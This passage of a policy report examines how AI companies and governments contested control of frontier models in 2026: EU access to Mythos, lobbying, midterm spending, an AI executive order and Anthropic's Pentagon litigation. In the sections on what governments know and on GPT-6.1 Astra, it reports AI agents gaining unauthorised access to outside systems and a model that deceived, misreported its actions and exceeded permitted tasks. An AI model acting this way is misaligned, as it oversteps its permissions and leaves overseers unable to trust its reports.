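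According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that once the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

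This was an agreement in principle. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure. Less than two weeks later, the US order cut off foreign users of Mythos 5. The Commission confirmed only in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. OpenAI was quicker to give EU bodies access. It was already sharing a specialised cyber model with the AI Office in May, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

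It's unclear how much of the delay Anthropic caused. The Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement, and the security arrangements and the American order could both have contributed to the delay. But for most of those months the EU, with about 450 million people and the most detailed AI law in the world, had to negotiate with a company for access to a model that could hack its banks, and how long it waited depended a good deal on which company it was asking.

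### What governments know

The Commission was also trying to check a claim which Anthropic was in the best position to make. A government usually learns what a new model can do from the company that trained it, because the company has the model, the test results and the people who ran the tests.

Companies also decide when to disclose accidents and whether to search for them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, months after its engineers first noticed signs of trouble. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, of its models getting into real organisations' systems, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). An outsider could not have run that search without Anthropic's permission. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global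 affairs, has since asked for laws that would require companies to promptly notify affected organisations and report other serious incidents to the federal government. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by Lehane, also concedes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks.

Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable models may become before their makers have to prove that the safeguards are good enough. It wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are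 difficult to compare between laboratories. If governments adopted the measure as it stands, they would be enforcing the limits with scores that the companies calculate themselves.

Direct access to the models is better, but it isn't enough by itself. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a version with different safeguards could give different results. Testing also requires staff, and The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcing the law with 36 people.

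### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. OpenAI had planned to launch Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, as a model that could handle more complicated tasks with less help from people. It announced the decision to shelve it on 28 September.

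In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the gains were not enough, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

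OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision. The public found out through *The Wall Street Journal* and the company's statements. If OpenAI had decided to launch, it would not have needed approval from a US regulator, because the federal review of new models that began in August is voluntary.

The decision is evidence that a company can turn down a product because of its own tests. But it was not an especially hard decision, because customers don't want an assistant that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did, so safety and commercial interest mostly favored the same choice. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI also had other new products to sell, having released three GPT-6 models that month. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Holding back a model that customers loved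 and that was dangerous mainly to other people would be a tougher test of private restraint. Mythos Preview comes closer to that, since Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting it.

### Can one company slow down?

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the heads of the leading American laboratories said that AI was advancing too fast. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all backed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown,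 in case one became necessary.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan requires other companies and, eventually, other countries to take part.

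A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its customers and its place at the frontier, and a rival may still build the dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that each company, acting alone and in good faith, ends up moving faster than any of them thinks wise. The companies could fix this by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement may breach competition law, so Amodei asked for exemptions in specific areas. He thinks even a united American industry can slow down only by as much as its lead over China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

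The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a company can slow itself down, because OpenAI held back a model without an agreement, an exemption or a law. OpenAI had also paused some of its training, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared both companies to take steps like these, saying that otherwise their appeal would look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Altman said that companies shouldn't wait for legislation before strengthening their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

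The narrower claim, that no company can slow the whole field, still stands. Nothing suggests that rivals held anything back because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The delays were also short. Six weeks is about a tenth of the shortest delay that Amodei says would help, and a company that can withstand a month's delay may not withstand a year's, particularly with compute bills like Anthropic's. Withholding a product is also easier than forgoing the training behind it, since the company can still use what it learned in the next model.

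The companies' power is significantly limited because each controls only its own models. None of them decides how fast frontier AI as a whole develops, which may be the more important question for the public. The US government could at least try to set the pace for American companies, but President Trump has so far rejected calls to slow down, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China.

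### The case for leaving it to companies

One argument for letting companies decide is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a day to say hello. Project Glasswing gives this argument some support, since Anthropic had partners fixing software within weeks, while the EU's powers over such models were still four months away. But governments can sometimes act quickly too. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after Anthropic launched the models. Governments are slow at building procedures, which is a reason to let companies act first in an emergency but a weak reason to let them keep deciding once the situation has become routine.

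The companies also know more than officials do. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) is the judgment of an independent software developer with no evident stake in the decision, and many officials would have struggled to reach it as quickly. Anthropic knew its model well enough to see that a general release would be dangerous, but this knowledge could not settle whether a European central bank should get access later than an American chip maker. That depends on whose losses matter most, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

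Another argument for letting companies make these decisions is that they are independent of politics. UN Today, a magazine for United Nations staff, reports that some policymakers fear government control of such powerful tools could lead to a state monopoly and invite tyranny. The fear is reasonable. A government that thinks the winner of the AI race wins everything might well have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra released, and the Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. But a company that is independent of government is also not accountable to voters, and it still has to please investors. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Altman also considers one laboratory ending up with too much power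 to be one of the main ways AI could go badly.

Neither company argues that private control should be permanent. Anthropic has called for binding audits of frontier models, The Decoder reports, and OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. For now, the evaluators both companies have promised to let in will be able to examine almost everything and report their findings, but they won't be able to stop a release.

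## How companies influence the rules written for them

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask Congress for binding rules and pay lobbyists to influence what those rules contain. Banks and chemical makers do the same, and legislators who never spoke to an industry would probably write worse laws for it. It is harder to establish how often AI companies change a decision, and whether the public loses when they do.

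### Lobbying

American companies that lobby Congress or federal officials must report their spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. When Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, it spent at least $50,000 a quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

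Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $5.3 million in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six of the companies early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

These sums are tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $2.11 million on computing and infrastructure in about half an hour. The filings also show little about what the lobbying achieved. Companies list the bills they discussed but don't have to give their position on each provision. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense doesn't show that anyone changed a decision.

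Nvidia's case suggests that total lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence. In July 2025, Axios (2025) noted that the company was winning a lot in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House later dropped a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia had wanted this, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had regular access to President Trump. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects the new Congress to ask whether industry pressure affected the export licences. Testimony on that question would be far better evidence of influence than a spending total.

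### Election spending

Companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. The table's fundraising figures are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its spending figures and results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

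| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other individuals |
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to add their own |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
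| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a non-profit in the Public First network and barred the group from spending it on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for other work frees other donors' money for campaigning.

Voters often could not tell that an election ad had anything to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

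The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him, and a Public First super PAC spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which cites figures from CNBC. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. The attack may have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that he was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future singled him out.

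Leading the Future also lost some support as a result of winning the race. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. By Sledge's count, the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but many ran in safe seats. Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, it spent heavily on a Republican senator who lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

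None of this shows what effect the spending had. Both networks chose their candidates partly for reasons that also affect who wins, and a large national swing to the Democrats also affected the results. To isolate the effect, an analyst would need to compare these candidates with similar ones who got none of the money.

Polls don't settle how much voters cared about AI either. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 per cent chose AI or data centres as the most important. Yet in an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called the two subjects a "major" or "crucial" factor. These results are compatible, because a voter can have several major concerns but only one main one, and a question that mentions AI prompts people to think of it. Voters also passed more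 than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local contests. He still expects strong AI legislation to follow, partly because legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. That fear may be the most important effect of election money, but it is almost impossible to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce. Supporting a candidate also does not always secure their agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

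### The order that Trump didn't sign

The clearest case of companies' direct access to a leader involves an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials drafted it in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with substantial input from technology companies over several weeks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft, most of which directed federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems.

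The contested part would have set up a government review of models before their public release. A company could ask officials whether its model was powerful enough to qualify, based on a threshold the National Security Agency would set using classified tests. The company could then give the government and selected partners early access, so that they could find and repair vulnerable software before attackers had the model. Companies would hand models over between 14 and 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Participation would have been voluntary, and the text expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

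The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for the order on the afternoon of 21 May. Trump called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning without telling the officials in charge. Earlier that week, Sacks had said he could accept the order, although he wanted a shorter review.

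Sacks argued that companies would feel obliged to wait for clearance whatever the order said, that reviews could hold up even minor updates, and that a later administration could use the system more harshly. Officials answered that minor updates were outside the process and that a future president would not be bound by the order anyway, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump. Minutes later, he walked away*. Their second answer is only partly convincing. A future president could write a stricter order from scratch, but making a review compulsory is easier once the tests and staff exist.

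Accounts differ on who else changed Trump's mind. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also warned him about the order. Musk replied that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and didn't know what was in the order, according to Enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Trump may have needed little persuading from Sacks.

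AI companies were divided over the draft order. Chris Lehane of OpenAI broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the review to 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the draft was about as mild as a serious response to frontier AI could be.

Chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross then revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told officials that the administration couldn't put off an order forever. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump agreed on 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony. Officials had made few other substantive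 changes to it.

The objectors therefore won a twelve-day delay and cut the longest review by two-thirds. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory, but he did not. Company leaders, however, keep their access only as long as it suits the president. After the midterms, the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

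### Expertise, drafts and staff

Companies can also influence rules by helping to write them. Officials need technical facts and workable wording, and some lobbying money pays for advice and draft proposals. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that when House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025, they said it would develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others. One of its co-chairs, Valerie Foushee, later won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). This support doesn't show that money shaped her views, because Public First looks for candidates who already agree with it.

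Technical advice from companies can influence regulation even when nobody acts improperly. If regulators based safety limits on perplexity, as OpenAI has proposed, the company would have influenced which models the limits covered just by suggesting the measure. The Trump administration considered giving companies a much larger role. It circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

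Think tanks supply expertise too, and companies fund some of them. This funding is a reason to read their work carefully, but it doesn't predict their conclusions. Google, Amazon and Meta all give money to the Brookings Institution, which disclosed this at the end of *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). In it, two former regulators attack the largest technology companies for making their own rules.

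The same caution applies to officials who come from industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points to Sacks, to Jacob Helberg of the defence software company Palantir, and to Michael Kratsios, who moved from the data company Scale AI to become Trump's science adviser. Such officials may bring the industry's assumptions into government, or hope to return to jobs in the industry. But Kratsios was one of the officials who briefed Sacks on the order that Sacks then derailed. A list of names isn't enough to establish whether officials from industry decide differently from their colleagues, which would require comparing many decisions.

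### The China argument

Sacks also told Trump that long reviews could give China an advantage. According to the AI Now Institute, people speaking for the industry have used this argument since the mid-2010s, including against a federal privacy law and a set of antitrust bills in 2022. One of Leading the Future's first election ads also used it, promising that the group's Texas candidate would support technology investment "so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

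The argument works against a particular rule only if the rule would slow American development enough for Chinese companies to benefit, and if losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent. A 90-day review would have been unlikely to meet the first condition. It would have delayed a model's release, along with some revenue and user feedback, but the company could have kept training the next model and using the finished one internally. A long halt to training would be more likely to slow development that much, as even Amodei accepts.

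Concern about China can also lead officials to support regulation. Some backed the May draft because they feared that, without a review, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure. WIRED reports that the United States had put off exploring a similar framework with China until it settled its own policy, so blocking the order also delayed those talks. Chip companies have found that rivalry with China can cost them money, because it is the main justification for the export controls on their products.

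### Capture or persuasion?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss set a demanding test for regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the move. Ordinary persuasion can produce the same meetings and amended drafts, but in that case the official has heard a good argument and the public is no worse off.

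The executive order meets part of this test. The review became shorter, as some companies had wanted, and people with interests in the industry had pressed for changes. It is much less clear that the public lost. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the government's testing centre could keep up with 90-day reviews, noting that companies recently released six models in three months. Thirty days might be enough to fix the most urgent flaws. The case for capture would be much stronger if internal records showed that officials thought 30 days too short for proper tests and accepted it to please the companies, or if there were a run of similar decisions.

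In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Fifteen of the experts described companies influencing which issues governments take up, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and ten described influence over academic research. The interviews are a useful guide to where regulatory capture might happen, but they can't establish how often it does. In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) argues that AI companies also shape treaties and foreign law, so that rules in one country leave them free to continue harmful practices elsewhere. Her argument is a legal one and does not measure the companies' influence either.

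The two sides in American AI politics accuse each other of regulatory capture. Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening the public into supporting rules that would protect it from competition by start-ups. Some safety rules could do that, since a large company can pay for lawyers and audits more easily than a start-up can. But the version of Bores's bill that New York's legislature passed covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train frontier models.

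### The campaign against state laws

The industry's biggest known failure is its campaign to have Congress override state AI laws. Many companies would prefer one national standard to fifty different ones, which is reasonable. Critics object that overriding state laws without passing a strong federal law would leave little regulation.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters in states of both parties. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. According to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, Congress hadn't given the companies what they wanted by the summer of 2026 either. Meta has set aside $65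 million for state elections, which suggests it expects the states to keep their powers. After the midterms, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* judged that Congress was far less likely to override state laws, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

Americans want more AI regulation than they have. In a Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52 per cent of registered voters said companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 per cent disagreed. Corporate capture of policy could explain the gap between these preferences and the law, but so could voters caring more about other issues and Congress struggling to pass anything.

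Federal laws in the United States are easier to block than to pass. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A company that prefers the present rules has to stop a bill at only one of these stages, while the binding rules that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for would have to get through all of them.

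## What a home government can force a company to do

Congress has passed few laws on AI, but the president and federal departments can use existing laws. Congress wrote most of these for other targets, such as foreign spies, arms exporters and wartime factories. In 2026 officials used several of them against AI companies. In other cases officials only made requests, but the companies could guess what might happen if they refused.

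| Lever | Legal basis | Recent use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's models | Anthropic refused |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Two procurement laws | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026 | One designation struck down, the other in force |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic switched both off; controls lifted after 18 days |
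| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026 | Not used |
| Security requests | None | The National Security Agency reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research | Partial cooperation |
| Informal pressure | None | Officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 | OpenAI agreed |

A supply-chain risk designation bars a supplier's products from certain government work on security grounds. Anthropic challenged two such designations, and the courts disagreed about much of what had happened.

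### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had also cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks its target and fires without a human decision.

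In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own. He also argued that AI allows a kind of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

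The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

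Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department could not do without Claude, although the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

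Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, since it now takes in that much in little more than a day. Hegseth's order was far more dangerous, because Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute and also sell to the military. If officials had enforced the order literally, Anthropic might have lost much of its compute.

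Hegseth then signed formal designations under two different statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Meanwhile, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and other agencies were ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company predicted that if the orders stood, they would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

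### Two statutes, two courts

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 procurement law to go directly to an appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
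| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation in March, and ruled against all three in August. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which described Claude as a black box that might contain back doors. By August the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after handing it over. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a copy running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it.

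The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, and the memo based much of that claim on the company's statements to the press. Lin therefore found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech. She also found that the government had acted without first giving Anthropic a hearing, and that a company which openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and both sides agreed that it could choose its own suppliers.

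The Washington court had seemed more sympathetic to the government from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the court declined to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the article. The United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Trump's order.

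The D.C. Circuit's final ruling was *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had sometimes stopped government users from getting work done. The majority counted this as manipulation, even with what they called "noble intentions". Their finding of a risk did not depend on a back door, because the Pentagon will want newer versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each of them in training.

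The majority also upheld Hegseth's decision to remove Claude everywhere instead of reviewing each contractor's uses individually. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deceptive or subversive acts. Anthropic had done neither, since it stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat too.

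Her reading seems to fit a law about supply-chain security better, because the majority's has few obvious limits. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a cloud provider that can suspend service over an unpaid bill can also "deny" the government the use of a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would qualify as a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and presumably meant the change to matter.

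The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. The two courts disagree about why the government acted, but they also ruled on different acts. The Washington court upheld a ban on using Claude in a department's own systems and in its contractors' work for it. A department has an ordinary reason for such a ban when it can't get the contract term it wants. Lin struck down Hegseth's order, which forbade even a caterer on an army base from using Claude for its own accounts, a restriction the department had no such reason to impose.

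The surviving designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not the rest of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor. The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major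 cases since 2018. By early December there was no report of a decision.

### Who may limit the use of a weapon?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about who decides. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations, and the law sets the limits. A company that adds its own limits is making military policy without answering to voters. Those limits are also a practical problem, because a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to grant exceptions if the Pentagon called to ask for them. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military a critical system and keeping control over lawful uses of it.

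Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that it knew better than the buyer where its product fails. An engine maker that warns a customer not to fly above a certain height isn't taking command of the air force. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where the company was worried largely about reliability. It works less well for surveillance, because the company's worry that the law is too weak is a political judgement. However, "all lawful uses" protects the public only as well as the law does, and the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret.

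The two sides could have avoided a fight without settling this argument. Anthropic could refuse the sale and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, so the government had a way to get what it wanted without penalising anyone.

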